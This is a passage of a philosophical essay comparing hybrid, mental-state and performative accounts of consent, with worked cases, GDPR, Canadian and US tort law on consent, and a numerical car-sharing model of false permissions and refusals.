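The bioethicist Franklin Miller and the philosopher Alan Wertheimer give the consent-giver's state of mind even less weight. On their fair-transaction model, as Bolinger summarises it, a recipient may go ahead even without the other person's consent if the recipient has treated that person fairly and responds reasonably to what the recipient reasonably believes is an expression of consent.

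In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer criticise the view that consent is valid only if it is an autonomous authorisation. They argue that, in medical research, this view leaves researchers without fair notice of when they may enrol someone and threatens the reasonable limits on their responsibility for how well participants understand a study. The model they propose instead does not require comprehension for valid consent, according to *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, a column from the research ethics organisation PRIMR. The columnist admires the argument but isn't sure it is right.

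Bolinger describes her account as in the spirit of the fair-transaction model, with more of the details filled in. But the two seem to give different verdicts on Mix-up. On the fair-transaction model, the doctor apparently has permission, because she reasonably believes that the signature is the patient's and nothing suggests that she has treated the patient unfairly. The table compares the accounts, and its fair-transaction verdicts are inferred from the outline above.

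| Does the recipient have permission? | Hybrid | Hybrid with forfeiture | Bolinger | Fair transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold signs insincerely | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An owner absent-mindedly offers the car | No | Yes, if carelessness forfeits the claim | Yes | Yes |
| Mix-up | No | No | No | Apparently yes |
| Ruth is willing but silent at the window | No | No | Depends on the core account | No |

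The Mix-up case counts against the fair-transaction model. A patient who wakes up after an operation she never agreed to can complain about the operation itself, not just about the hospital's paperwork. A defender could reply that fairness requires the doctor to check with the patient in person. This check would often catch the mistake, but the model would then use fairness to explain most of what other accounts explain by consent. *Fair Consent Transactions and Ethical Pluralism* suggests that ethical pluralism, on which several independent considerations bear on what is permissible, may better explain the model's central insight. In that case, the doctor's fairness could count in her favour without settling whether she has permission.

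### Saying so makes it so

Manson's objection concerns what a public act of consent does. In *Permissive consent*, he borrows the philosopher David Enoch's distinction between two ways of giving someone a reason.

Suppose two people are walking under an umbrella and one remarks that the rain has stopped. The remark gives the other a reason to take the umbrella down, but only by triggering a reason they already had to do so once the rain stopped. By contrast, when a colonel orders an attack, the soldiers have a duty to attack because the colonel intends them to have it and they recognise that intention. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving.

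Intending to give someone a reason, and succeeding, is not enough to command them. Manson describes a dictator's son who holds no military rank and "orders" a soldier to attack. The soldier has a reason to obey because he fears the father. But the son has only exploited the soldier's existing reason to avoid the dictator's anger, so he has threatened the soldier rather than commanded him.

Consent lifts a duty instead of imposing one, so Manson widens the idea to robust reason-changing. A colonel who calls off the attack also lifts a duty, and does it in the same way as he imposed it. In Ruth's case, the steps are:

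1. Ruth intends to change Daniel's reasons for leaving her car alone.
2. She intends him to recognise this intention.
3. She intends the change in his reasons to depend on his recognising it.
4. She does something that aims to fulfil these intentions.

Ruth could fulfil them with a sentence, a nod or a prearranged code, but not by thought alone, because she cannot intend Daniel to recognise an act while doing nothing that he could recognise. Manson concludes that consent cannot be complete in the mind. He extends the argument to hybrid accounts on which the public act signals a private one, such as Malm's. Ruth's yes gives consent rather than informing Daniel of consent she has already given, just as the colonel's order does not inform the troops that he has already ordered an attack in his head.

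This is a good objection to a hybrid theorist who thinks that Ruth waives her right inwardly and then announces it. But a hybrid theorist could instead hold that Ruth's yes is the act that gives permission, and that her willingness is a condition for the act to succeed. Similarly, a cheque transfers money rather than reporting an earlier transfer, but it bounces if the account is empty. This version of the hybrid account is compatible with all four of Manson's steps and adds willingness as a fifth requirement.

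In an example of Manson's, a patient signs a consent form, and the surgeon thanks her and promises to take the information into account when considering whether he may treat her. His reply is absurd because her decision was supposed to settle the matter. If consent also requires inner willingness, the surgeon seems to have a reason to keep wondering whether he may treat her after she has signed. But he already has reason to wonder whether she understood the form and whether her family pressured her, and those doubts are not absurd. Her signature can settle what she has decided while leaving open whether the conditions for a valid decision are met.

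### Testing the hybrid on Manson's cases

The argument therefore depends on whether consent requires willingness. Manson's main evidence against this requirement is the BOSS case, in which an employee insincerely offers her boss a ride on a motorcycle she thinks is broken. On the stricter hybrid account she does not consent, but Manson thinks she does.

A reviewer of Manson's paper suggested that the employee consents conditionally, permitting the ride if the motorcycle works. She would then be like someone who bets on a horse after hearing that it is sure to win, and who cannot complain when it loses. To rule this out, Manson changes the case so that she has disabled the motorcycle herself in order to make the offer safely. It would then be very odd to say that she has set aside her objection in case the engine starts. He adds that betting supports his own view, since an insincere bet still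 has to be paid and a bet made only in the mind is not a bet.

In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha distinguishes two ways to place conditions on consent. People can limit its scope, waiving some claims and keeping others, or they can make it conditional whether they waive any claims at all. The employee does neither, so the distinction doesn't support the reviewer's suggestion. She mentions no condition to her boss, and she would have refused if she had thought about a working motorcycle.

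A better reply for the hybrid theorist is that the employee never consented to the ride but forfeited any complaint about it by deliberately misleading her boss. This matches Manson's verdict that the boss does not wrong her.

BOSS is also problematic as evidence for Manson's own theory. When he introduces the case, he stipulates that the employee wants others to believe falsely that she intends to change what her boss may do. If that belief is false, she lacks the intention in step 1 and has not consented on his account either. In his conclusion, however, he describes her as having that intention. The case supports him only on this later description, on which she means to give a permission that she expects to be useless.

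*Giving Consent* (2025) argues instead that people consent by doing something exactly when they believe that doing it gives someone permission. Whether the employee consents then depends on whether she thinks she is giving an empty permission or only pretending to give one, and the case can be described either way. A hybrid theorist could adopt this belief as the inner condition. That would make BOSS much easier to handle, but it would drop the requirement of willingness, since people can believe they are giving permission while privately objecting to what they permit.

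In the SUITOR case, a woman is willing to have her hand kissed but refuses aloud. The case is not a problem for hybrid theorists, who agree with Manson that a suitor who kisses her hand anyway wrongs her, because she did not express her willingness. Only a mental-state theorist has to say that he is blameworthy but does not wrong her.

Manson's remaining case divides hybrid theorists. A woman leaves a note permitting someone to ride her motorcycle, and that person takes the motorcycle without seeing the note. Manson holds that the rider is blameworthy but does not wrong the owner, because she had already given permission when she left the note. Hybrid theorists who require only an attempt at expression can agree, but those who require uptake have to say that the rider had no permission.

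*Consent, Uptake, and Wronging* (2025) gives the more demanding hybrid theorist some support. It argues that a duty of this kind requires the recipient to treat consent as a constraint on what to do. Recipients who act without recognising that they have consent therefore violate the duty, even if the consent-giver has done everything she can. By this reasoning, the rider wrongs the owner of the motorcycle.

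That conclusion is harsh on an owner who wanted to give permission and wrote it down, but it fits Manson's third step better than his verdict does. If the owner intends the change in the rider's reasons to depend on the rider recognising her intention, it is puzzling that the change occurs when the rider recognises nothing. Manson replies that an act of consent has to aim at recognition but need not achieve it. This explains how the owner can have performed the act, but not why the act takes effect before the rider recognises her intention, when she meant its effect to depend on that recognition.

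### Two separate protections

Bolinger and Manson would drop the willingness condition or replace it with an intention. Keiser thinks willingness and expression both matter, but she objects to combining them in a single act of consent.

For Keiser, whatever plays the role of consent must manifest a person's agency, be directed at a particular act, and release someone else from a duty owed to that person. She argues that two kinds of thing play this role, for different reasons, whereas theorists have assumed that exactly one does.

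Acting against someone's will can wrong them, and a willing attitude removes that wrong. Taking an unjustified risk of acting against their will can also wrong them, and an expression of willingness removes that wrong by lowering the risk. Keiser supports the claim about risk with a widely accepted test, on which a duty is owed to a particular person if that person can legitimately blame whoever violates it and hold them to account. A person can do this if a stranger endangers them with a partly loaded gun, even if the gun doesn't fire, and so can someone whose partner went ahead without finding out whether they were willing.

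Consent can protect people from acts against their will and from unjustified risks of such acts, and either protection can fail without the other. If Sara is willing but gives no sign of it, and Sid goes ahead anyway, he does not act against her will, but he may wrong her by taking the risk. If a person says yes while privately objecting, the recipient takes no unjustified risk but still acts against that person's will. On Keiser's view, which she calls consent pluralism, the attitude and the behaviour are separate sources of permission whose weight depends on context.

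On this view, willingness and expression each remove a separate moral objection rather than combining to produce a new moral reason. A hybrid account defines consent as the pair, so it obscures which objection remains when one of them is missing. Dougherty makes a parallel proposal for the law, with a separate offence for each violation.

The objection is fair against anyone who only defines consent as the two conditions together, but a hybrid theorist can also give a separate reason for each condition. A motorist needs both a licence and insurance to drive legally. The licence protects other people from incompetence and the insurance protects them from unpaid bills, yet "allowed to drive" is still a useful status that requires both. Similarly, recipients of consent need to know whether they have permission when they decide what to do, while people judging them afterwards need to know what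 was missing.

A bolder reply is that expression does more than reduce risk. Healey argues that when people ask and answer openly, they can see that they treat each other's decisions as settling the matter. If he is right, expression has a value that even perfect evidence of willingness could not replace. Keiser's account would then be incomplete, because she holds that behaviour gets all its moral importance from the attitude it is evidence of.

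Räty responds to the more general suggestion that consent may not be a single phenomenon. She maintains that it is a single normative power, whose essential feature is that it releases other people from obligations. But she agrees that what it takes to use this power can depend on the relationship, the risks and how stringent the obligation is. Her view preserves the unity that Keiser denies, but it does not help a hybrid theorist who requires the same two conditions everywhere, because she allows the requirements to vary.

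The views disagree less in practice than in theory. The table applies three views to high-stakes acts. Its results for the disjunctive account rest on the assumptions that a mental-state account fills the core clause and that nothing undermines the spoken yes.

| High-stakes act | Keiser | Hybrid | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, and says so | Permission | Permission | Permission |
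| Willing and silent, but the recipient has very good evidence | Permission | No permission | Permission |
| Willing and silent, and the recipient has little evidence | No permission | No permission | Permission |
| Unwilling, but says yes | No permission | No permission | Permission |

Keiser holds that the recipient of a high-stakes permission needs both the other person's willingness and good enough evidence of it. Her account also has two conditions, but with evidence in place of expression. She rejects the disjunctive account as too weak because, on that account, one protection is enough for permission. A hybrid theorist can therefore use her argument against Bolinger, but both the theorist and Keiser then face Beth's problem again. They disagree only about people who are silent but whose willingness is hardly in doubt.

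### Mona and Lisa

Keiser illustrates that disagreement with Mona and Lisa, long-term partners who trust each other. One morning Lisa sleeps through her alarm and Mona wakes her with a kiss. Lisa is not opposed to the kiss, but she has not said or done anything to convey this. Mona knows her well enough that she takes no unjustified risk. Keiser concludes that Mona does not wrong Lisa in either way, and that a hybrid account is too demanding because it implies that Mona lacked permission.

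Whether the case counts against hybrid theories depends on what the inner condition is. Keiser assumes that people have preferences while they sleep, which is plausible if the condition is merely not being opposed. It is much less plausible that a sleeping person can waive an objection. If consent requires waiving one, Lisa doesn't consent that morning on a mental-state account either, so the case doesn't count against hybrid theories in particular. Keiser offers a version that avoids this problem, in which Lisa only pretends to be asleep. She can then waive her objection as Mona leans over, while still conveying nothing.

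A hybrid theorist might look for the missing expression in Lisa's past behaviour. For example, she may have smiled every previous time Mona woke her this way. Keiser rejects this reply because people's preferences and circumstances change, and agreeing to intimacy with someone once does not mean agreeing to it on every later occasion.

She is right that a pattern of past acceptance is not by itself permission for the future. Lisa's smiles expressed how she felt on those mornings, and they are good evidence of how she feels today. But a hybrid theorist who counts any good evidence as expression has in effect adopted Keiser's view.

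Lisa might instead have given a standing permission earlier by saying, "Wake me with a kiss if I sleep through the alarm." This expression would cover future mornings, but only for a particular act, and she could withdraw it at any time. Ruth could also tell Daniel that he may take her car on Sundays unless she says otherwise, and nobody would think she had to repeat it every week. Keiser's objection to unlimited agreement does not apply to permissions like these. If Lisa's willingness continues, a hybrid theorist can say that both conditions are met.

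This reply is limited, because Keiser can stipulate that the couple never discussed the matter and that Mona has never done it before. Räty's work on relationships suggests another reply. She observes that some permissions are part of a relationship. Friends, for example, may put a hand on each other's shoulder, but strangers may not. Mona might have permission to kiss Lisa awake because they are partners, and so need no fresh consent. But suppose Lisa silently objects this morning because she is still angry about an argument. If the relationship alone gives permission, the kiss does not wrong her. If the kiss would wrong her, as Keiser presumably thinks, the relationship is not enough and her attitude still matters.

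The remaining option is to accept that Mona acts without consent but deny that this is a problem. Renzo's porch example supports this, since he thinks Katya may be permitted to save her neighbour's porch without the neighbour's full-blooded consent. Mona is in a similar position. She would have drawn the same conclusion from the same history even if Lisa had decided a minute earlier that she wanted to be left alone. So Mona is responding to what she knows about Lisa in general rather than to a decision Lisa has made.

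This makes it plausible that Mona lacks consent in the fullest sense, but a hybrid theorist still has to explain why she does nothing wrong. Dougherty relaxes the demand for communication when little is at stake, and a kiss between long-term partners plausibly qualifies. But a theorist who relaxes the demand because the kiss matters little, or because Mona can be nearly certain her partner is willing, concedes that expression was needed mainly to control risk. Keiser then explains the case better, unless expression also has the kind of value Healey describes.

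### Which hybrids each objection reaches

Bolinger's objection applies equally to every hybrid account, because each has an inner condition that the recipient cannot observe, whether that condition is willingness, an intention or a belief. Forfeiture removes most of the objection's force when the consent-giver has lied, but less of it when the mistake was honest. The version of Mona and Lisa in which Lisa is awake and has never expressed anything about such a kiss also counts against every hybrid account that requires expression without exception.

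Manson's argument that consent is not a report applies only to views on which the consent-giver completes the consent in private and then announces it. BOSS is a problem only for accounts that require willingness, and the unread note is a problem only for accounts that require uptake. Keiser's charge that a hybrid hides two protections is strongest against theorists who value expression solely as evidence. Theorists who value it for another reason need to explain what that reason is and why it should still matter when both people already know the answer.

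## How laws combine the two conditions

Keiser complained that a single definition makes it hard to see which protection has failed. Lawmakers have more options than philosophers because a law defines consent and also determines what a prosecutor has to prove, what a defendant can plead in reply and how heavy the penalty is. Willingness can matter for one of these and expression for another. The designs below differ mainly in how they treat someone who is willing but silent and someone who says yes while privately objecting.

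### One definition: European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations use information about people. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person the information is about, must show agreement by a statement or a clear affirmative action.

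The GDPR's definition of consent mentions both an inner state (wishes) and an outward sign (an indication). Whether it requires both depends on what "indication" means. In one sense, an indication has to be true, so smoke does not indicate a fire if nothing is burning. In another sense, it can be false, as when a driver leaves the left indicator flashing and goes straight on. If the first sense applies, someone who ticks a box while privately objecting has not indicated their wishes, so the definition is hybrid. If the second applies, that person has consented, as a performative theorist would say.

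The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this wording in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49, a German company, ran an online prize draw in 2013. The entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place cookies, small files that would track entrants' browsing for advertising. Entrants who objected had to untick it. A German federation of consumer organisations sued, and the German Federal Court of Justice asked the European court whether leaving the box ticked was valid consent.

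The court ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked was not valid consent under either the GDPR or the 1995 directive it replaced. It reasoned that an indication of wishes requires active behaviour, and that nobody could tell objectively whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed, because the user might not have read the text or even noticed the box. The GDPR's preamble also expressly excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as forms of consent.

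An entrant who read the text, was happy to accept the cookies and left the box ticked has therefore not consented. That rules out a mental-state reading of the GDPR. The court's concern about inattentive users suggests that a tick matters as evidence of a decision. But the entrants had not ticked the box themselves, so the court did not have to decide whether the wish is also necessary, and so whether a deliberate tick can fail without it.

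The case of a user who would never agree to tracking, but believes that her browser blocks it, tests whether the GDPR requires a wish as well as an indication. She clicks "accept" to get rid of a banner, and the blocker fails. If the indication is enough, the company has her consent. If the GDPR also requires the wish, the company has used her data without consent, however carefully it recorded the click. Other people who click "accept all" to get rid of a banner are a poorer test because they usually prefer being tracked to spending time on the settings, which is acquiescence in Westen's sense. If the website made refusal difficult, the problem is a lack of freedom.

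The wording favours the first answer, because it defines consent as an indication and uses the adjectives "free", "specific", "informed" and "unambiguous" to describe that indication. Article 7 also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that someone consented, and a click is much easier to record than a wish. A hybrid theorist could reply that a click is usually good evidence of a wish, and that demonstrating something does not require certainty. Still, the definition seems to require willingness only indirectly, through the conditions on how a person makes the indication.

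The stakes are lower than in a criminal case. People can withdraw consent at any time, although withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Consent is also one of six legal grounds for processing data, so an organisation without it may be able to rely on another, such as a contract or a legal obligation.

The Princeton policy that Ferzan and Westen criticised in 2017 has a similar ambiguity, with higher stakes. Suppose a student says yes convincingly and under no pressure, while privately objecting. The yes satisfies the policy's first sentence, which uses a reasonable-person standard, but not its second, which depends on what the student actually chooses. If consent must satisfy both sentences, the partner who relied on the yes has had non-consensual sex, and the university needs a separate rule to excuse them. If satisfying either sentence is enough, the partner has not violated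 the policy.

### Two stages of one offence: Canada

In 1994 a man in Edmonton interviewed a 17-year-old woman for a job and then made a series of sexual advances, although she said no to each one. The trial judge believed that she had not wanted him to touch her, but acquitted him because he thought her conduct amounted to "implied consent". The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that defence in *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999) and entered a conviction.

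Most serious crimes have two elements, the prohibited conduct (*actus reus*) and the guilty mind, and the court gave "consent" a different meaning for each. For the conduct element, only the complainant's state of mind matters. If the judge or jury believes her claim that she did not want the touching, there was no consent, "no matter how strongly her conduct may contradict that claim". What she said and did is relevant only as evidence of what she wanted. In another case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a verdict should rest on all the evidence, including the complainant's account of her state of mind before, during and after any sexual activity.

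At the guilty-mind stage, consent means that the complainant communicated agreement through words or conduct. A man therefore has no defence if he believes that a woman wants him to touch her but knows that she has not shown it. He also has no defence if he believes that silence or passivity is consent, because that is a mistake about the law.

Later decisions have kept the two stages separate. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2019) on *R. v. Barton*, a defendant must believe that the other person communicated agreement, not merely that she agreed. York University's *Incapacity Precludes, Not Vitiates, Consent in R v G.F* (2022) explains that in *R. v. G.F.* (2021), the court again treated consent at the conduct stage as a matter of the complainant's state of mind. The majority added that she cannot consent without the capacity to form a voluntary agreement.

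An appeal in the Courts of New Brunswick (2020) shows why the order matters. The appeal court held that the trial judge had made an error by merging the two stages and never deciding separately whether the prosecution had proved a lack of consent. Under *Ewanchuk*, a defendant who had no acceptable reason to think that his partner communicated agreement is still not guilty of sexual assault if she was in fact willing.

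The legislation has become stricter about expression without changing this structure. Section 273.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2018) defines consent as "voluntary agreement", which must be present at the time of the activity. Section 273.2 bars the defence of mistaken belief if the defendant did not take reasonable steps to find out whether the complainant was consenting. Since December 2018, it has also barred the defence if there is no evidence that the complainant expressed agreement by words or active conduct. Both sections were still in force in this form in June 2026.

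Let W mean that the complainant was willing, and B that the defendant believed, within these legal limits, that she had communicated agreement. To secure a conviction, the prosecution has to establish

not-W and not-B.

The defendant is therefore not guilty if

W or B.

Canadian law considers both willingness and communication, but it does not use a hybrid definition, under which consent is absent if either is missing. Prosecutors must prove that the complainant was unwilling and, where mistaken belief is available as a defence, that the defendant did not believe she had communicated agreement. If Parliament had adopted a hybrid definition, prosecutors could prove the conduct element by showing that she had expressed nothing, even if she was willing.

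An expressed refusal complicates the formula. Under section 273.1, there is no consent if the complainant "expresses, by words or conduct, a lack of agreement". Sue, who wanted to have sex with Sam but resisted to keep his interest, would apparently not have consented under Canadian law. This is hard to reconcile with *Ewanchuk*, where the majority described the absence of consent as purely subjective, though two of the judges thought the provision on expressed refusal applied as well. If R stands for an expressed refusal, the wording suggests that consent requires W and not-R. The person need not express agreement, but an expressed refusal rules out consent whatever they privately feel.

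### Either condition is enough: American tort law

Tort law sets out when one person must compensate another, for example for battery (harmful or offensive contact). In the United States, tort law is mostly state case law. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in Restatements, which courts often follow but are not bound by.

Section 12 of the 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* lists four categories of consent, any one of which is enough to prevent liability: actual consent, apparent consent, presumed consent and the emergency doctrine. According to the Institute's *Torts* project page, members approved the remaining sections on consent in 2021. The final volume has since been published, as Morinigo announced in *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*. Kenneth Simons, who led the drafting, still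 treats actual, apparent and presumed consent as each enough on its own in a 2026 abstract reproduced on LexBlog.

Actual consent is willingness to permit the conduct, whether or not the person communicates it. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons gives the example of Harry, an escape artist who announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. Penn, a jealous rival who has not heard the announcement, comes across him there at that time and punches him. Simons concludes that Penn is culpable, and might even be guilty of an attempted crime, but is not liable for battery.

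Harry did express his willingness, though not to Penn, so the example counts only against expression conditions that also require the recipient to notice or understand. The same is true of Simons's other example, in which Bob tells his best friend that he would like to kiss Aya, and Aya, unaware of this, kisses him on a dare.

In an older illustration from the second Restatement, a patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He also wants his tonsils out but forgets to mention it, and the surgeon removes them anyway. The second Restatement treats this as consent, though the patient never expressed it. Simons finds the example troubling, because doctors would have less incentive to ask for consent if an unspoken wish could protect them. He also reports finding no cases that discuss whether uncommunicated willingness is legally effective. American tort law therefore states the mental-state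 account clearly but provides little evidence of how courts would apply it.

Apparent consent protects someone who reasonably but perhaps mistakenly believes that the other person is willing. In Simons's main illustration, based on the 1891 vaccination case, a passenger tells a friend that she does not want the vaccine, but then joins the queue and holds out her arm. The nurse who vaccinates her is not liable. To distinguish this from actual consent, Simons imagines giving the passenger a truth serum afterwards and asking whether she had been willing. If she answers no, only the nurse's reasonable belief can prevent liability.

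Simons thinks that the passenger was wronged, even though the doctrine is called "apparent consent". He describes it as "a mens rea doctrine in actus reus clothing", because it excuses a reasonable mistake but sounds like a description of what the passenger did. Bolinger would probably hold that the nurse had permission. The passenger receives no compensation on either view, so the outcome in court does not show which of them is right about consent.

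Courts disagree about what can make a defendant's belief that the plaintiff consented reasonable. Some require the belief to rest on the plaintiff's own words or conduct. According to Simons, most courts that have considered the question do not, and he agrees with them. In one of his examples, Dana arrives at a dark, crowded party and hugs a stranger whose dress, height and hair match her wife's. On his view, Dana is not liable if her mistake was reasonable, even though the stranger did nothing to cause it.

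The narrower rule resembles Bolinger's principle that consent-givers should bear the consequences of mistakes they cause but not of other people's mistakes. Under this rule, the doctor in Mix-up, who relied on a form that the patient never signed, would not have the defence of apparent consent. The broader rule seems to protect the doctor, unless the law sets a stricter standard for medical treatment. Under the broader rule, a defendant needs good grounds for believing that the plaintiff was willing. The plaintiff's words are only the most common grounds, so apparent consent is not really an expression condition.

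Presumed consent goes further, because neither condition has to be met. Suppose a camper falls asleep by the fire and begins to shiver, and an acquaintance covers him with a sleeping bag. The camper has not decided anything, and the acquaintance knows this. Under the draft rule, the acquaintance is not liable if he was justified in acting without actual consent and had no reason to believe that the camper would have refused. Mona, who woke Lisa with a kiss, might use the same defense without claiming that Lisa consented in her sleep.

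Simons favours the mental-state conception of consent in tort law and thinks it is probably right for criminal law too. He allows that contract law may need a communicative conception, because people who make contracts have to be able to rely on the public terms of their agreement.

### Separate wrongs

Under the tort rules, Penn owes no damages for hitting a man who might have objected, for all Penn knew. A legislature can address this kind of conduct by creating a second offence instead of changing the definition of consent. *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (Dougherty 2018) develops such a proposal for sexual offences.

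He was responding to a dispute about affirmative consent policies, which prohibit sex with anyone who has not outwardly expressed consent. More than 1,400 American universities had adopted such policies when he wrote. Ferzan objects that these policies try to improve how others communicate by punishing people who, on her view of consent, are innocent because their partners were willing.

Dougherty argues that each of us has a Duty of Due Diligence to take adequate measures to find out whether a sexual partner is willing. He applies it to a couple much like Sid and Sara. One partner thinks the other is probably willing, but isn't sure and doesn't ask for fear of seeming inexperienced. If the duty exists, the partner who didn't ask has done something wrong even though the other was willing, so a proportionate penalty would not punish an innocent person.

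This defence does not depend on any particular theory of consent. A mental-state theorist can say that the couple's sex was consensual but that one of them failed in a duty to check. A theorist who requires outward behaviour can accept that duty while also holding that there was no consent. Dougherty leaves open whether negligence deserves punishment. Even if it does not, someone can neglect the duty knowingly or recklessly.

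Acting without expressed consent is the same as failing to investigate only if nothing but a clear expression is adequate evidence of willingness, and Dougherty accepts that there are exceptions. Long-term partners may sometimes know enough without a word or gesture, in which case an affirmative consent policy would penalise someone who had not neglected any duty. He therefore suggests that laws and codes could prohibit the failure to investigate directly. Such a rule would match the wrong more closely but would be less clear. People generally know whether their partner has said yes, but it is harder to predict what evidence a panel will regard as adequate.

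The American Law Institute considered a similar division for the Model Penal Code, its template for state criminal law. Dougherty reports that drafts of the revised provisions on sexual offences included several felonies and a misdemeanour of sex without consent, with a maximum sentence of one year for the misdemeanour. The drafts defined consent as positive agreement communicated by words or actions. The Institute rejected that proposal in 2016 and defined consent as willingness instead.

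Pennsylvania has a separate offence based on expressed refusal. Its Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that sex after the other person has said no was a misdemeanour even without force, and the legislature made it a felony the following year. Ferzan and Westen compare "no" under this law to an umpire's call of "time out", which stops play whatever the umpire privately meant. Dougherty's duty covers more cases, because a person can breach it when the partner has said nothing.

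### Identifying the harm and preventing it

Ferzan and Westen both think that an inner choice better captures the harm of rape, but they treat the question of which rule would best protect people from that harm as separate. A rule can be deliberately broader than the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, American police have to read suspects their rights even when the suspect is a professor of criminal procedure, because deciding case by case who needs the warning would leave too many people unprotected.

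A less drastic solution would be to keep an attitude rule and convict defendants whose mistakes about willingness were unreasonable. Ferzan and Westen doubt that this is enough, because what is reasonable depends partly on local habits. They cite a 1999 survey in which students reported that they most often signalled consent by not resisting. But some unwilling people freeze out of fear, which can look the same, and a jury might find it reasonable to mistake this for consent.

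Redefining consent as an expression does not alone protect people who freeze, because silence can express agreement. To protect them, a legislature has to rule that silence is not consent, even where both partners would have understood it as a yes. It could go further and require a spoken yes, or rule that a spoken no always makes sex unlawful.

Each of these rules will cover some people who read their partners correctly. Ferzan and Westen acknowledge this troubles one of them more than the other. They also raise a problem of fair notice, which they compare to changing traffic lights to purple and orange. Drivers who have not heard about the change may stop or go at the wrong times without being careless.

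They also worry that people will learn the required words and press their partners to say them. A court would then have to decide whether the yes was given freely, as it already does under existing rules. The requirement also applies to both partners, so a woman who gives in to a man's pressure without obtaining a yes from him could be accused under the same rule.

The spread of affirmative consent rules gives hybrid theorists only weak evidence that expression is part of consent. A legislature may believe that consent is a state of mind and still require expression, because expression is easier to prove or because asking prevents mistakes. The spread of these rules is better evidence that many institutions do not trust people to judge willingness without outward expression.

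The table compares the designs in the two disputed cases. In both, everyone is competent, informed and under no pressure. The recipient of silent consent has little evidence of willingness, while the recipient of an insincere yes has taken reasonable care and believes it. The entries for Princeton follow Ferzan and Westen's reading of its two sentences.

| Legal design | Willing, but silent | Unwilling, but says yes |
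|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No consent, so the organisation needs another legal ground | Probably consent |
| Princeton policy, if both standards apply | No consent | No consent, so the recipient needs an excuse |
| Princeton policy, if either standard is enough | Consent | Consent |
| Canadian criminal law | Consent, so no completed sexual assault, though an attempt is possible | No consent, but the recipient's mistaken belief is a defence |
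| Restatement (Third) of Torts | No liability, because of actual consent | No liability, because of apparent consent |
| Separate offences, following Dougherty | Failure to investigate, whether or not there was consent | No failure to investigate; whether there was consent depends on the definition |

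## How a two-part test changes mistakes

Under each of these laws, someone has to judge from the outside whether another person consented. A definition specifies what must be true for Ruth to have consented to Daniel taking her car, but Daniel also needs a test he can apply before he drives off. He can hear Ruth say yes, but he cannot observe her willingness, as Bolinger stresses, so he can only look for more evidence of it. In practice, a two-part test combines a yes with a second sign that the person is willing.

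Stubbs, in the abstract of a graduate talk at the University of California, Irvine, treats the fact of consent and the test for it as separate questions. She argues that someone reasonably believes a sexual partner consents if they are justified in believing that the partner would say yes if asked about the particular act at that moment. If unwilling people sometimes say yes, someone could correctly predict a partner's answer and still be wrong about the partner's willingness. How much this matters depends on how often it happens.

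### A thousand car owners

Suppose a car-sharing scheme asks 1,000 owners whether a neighbour may borrow their car on Saturday. All are competent, informed and under no pressure. Of the 600 who are willing, 90% say yes and the rest never reply. Of the 400 who are unwilling, 10% say yes anyway, perhaps to seem generous.

If the organiser lends out a car whenever its owner says yes, the cars come from 540 willing owners and 40 unwilling ones. The 40 unwilling cases are false permissions, in which a neighbour goes ahead without the owner's willingness. The 60 cases in which willing owners never replied are false refusals, in which the neighbour holds back although the owner was willing.

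The organiser now also requires owners who said yes to leave a key in a lockbox on Saturday morning. Of the willing owners, 85% leave a key and the rest forget, while 20% of the unwilling owners leave one. We assume for now that these rates do not depend on whether the owner said yes. The second check then reduces correct permissions from 540 to 459 and false ones from 40 to 8. The table adds two other rules for comparison.

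| Rule | Correct permissions | False permissions | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes alone | 540 | 40 | 60 |
| Key alone | 510 | 80 | 90 |
| Yes and key | 459 | 8 | 141 |
| Yes or key | 591 | 112 | 9 |

Requiring both inner willingness and outward expression raises the share of borrowed cars with willing owners from 93% to 98%. But the total number of mistakes also rises, from 100 to 149, because the key check removes 32 false permissions but blocks 81 loans that owners are willing to make.

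Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. If a false permission costs F and a false refusal costs R, the check pays only if

32F > 81R, or F/R > 81/32 ≈ 2.5.

To justify the two-part test, a false permission has to be more than about two and a half times as bad as a false refusal. That is easy to believe for surgery but less obvious for borrowing a mug.

The threshold also depends on how many people are willing. If 900 of the 1,000 owners were willing and nothing else changed, the check would block about 122 willing owners to stop 8 false permissions, so a false permission would have to be about 15 times as bad as a false refusal for the check to be worthwhile. If only 200 were willing, the check would block 27 willing owners and stop 64 false permissions, so it would be worthwhile even if a false refusal were twice as bad as a false permission. A second check is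 therefore most useful where unwillingness is common, and a rule that works well for requests from strangers may be a nuisance among close friends.

Some people will object that no number of inconvenienced owners could justify one false permission, because a false permission violates someone's right, whereas a neighbour who does not borrow a car wrongs nobody. But the same reasoning would support a third check, and a fourth. With the same pass rates, a third check would block 69 more willing owners to remove about 6 false permissions, so F/R would have to exceed 10.8 for the check to be worthwhile. For a fourth, it would have to exceed 45. Anyone who stops adding checks at some point is treating a false permission as only finitely worse than blocking a willing owner. Consent is also supposed to let people have things they want, such as Arnold's operation, and enough checks would prevent that.

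An organiser can often reduce the harm of false refusals instead. The organiser could phone the 113 owners who said yes but left no key. If a call settles the matter, the willing owners lose only a minute and can still lend their cars. A false permission is usually harder to undo.

Bolinger reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. She argues that if a mistake would do significant harm, mostly to the consent-giver, the recipient may not rely on a moderately good signal when a much better one is easily available. Friendliness and apparent flirting, for example, are weak evidence that someone wants intimacy, and asking is easy. On her main version of the rule, a recipient who relies on the weak signal gets no permission from it, so whether there is permission depends partly on how well the recipient checked. She also mentions a less demanding version, on which the recipient has permission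 but is to blame for not seeking better evidence.

### Two checks with the same weakness

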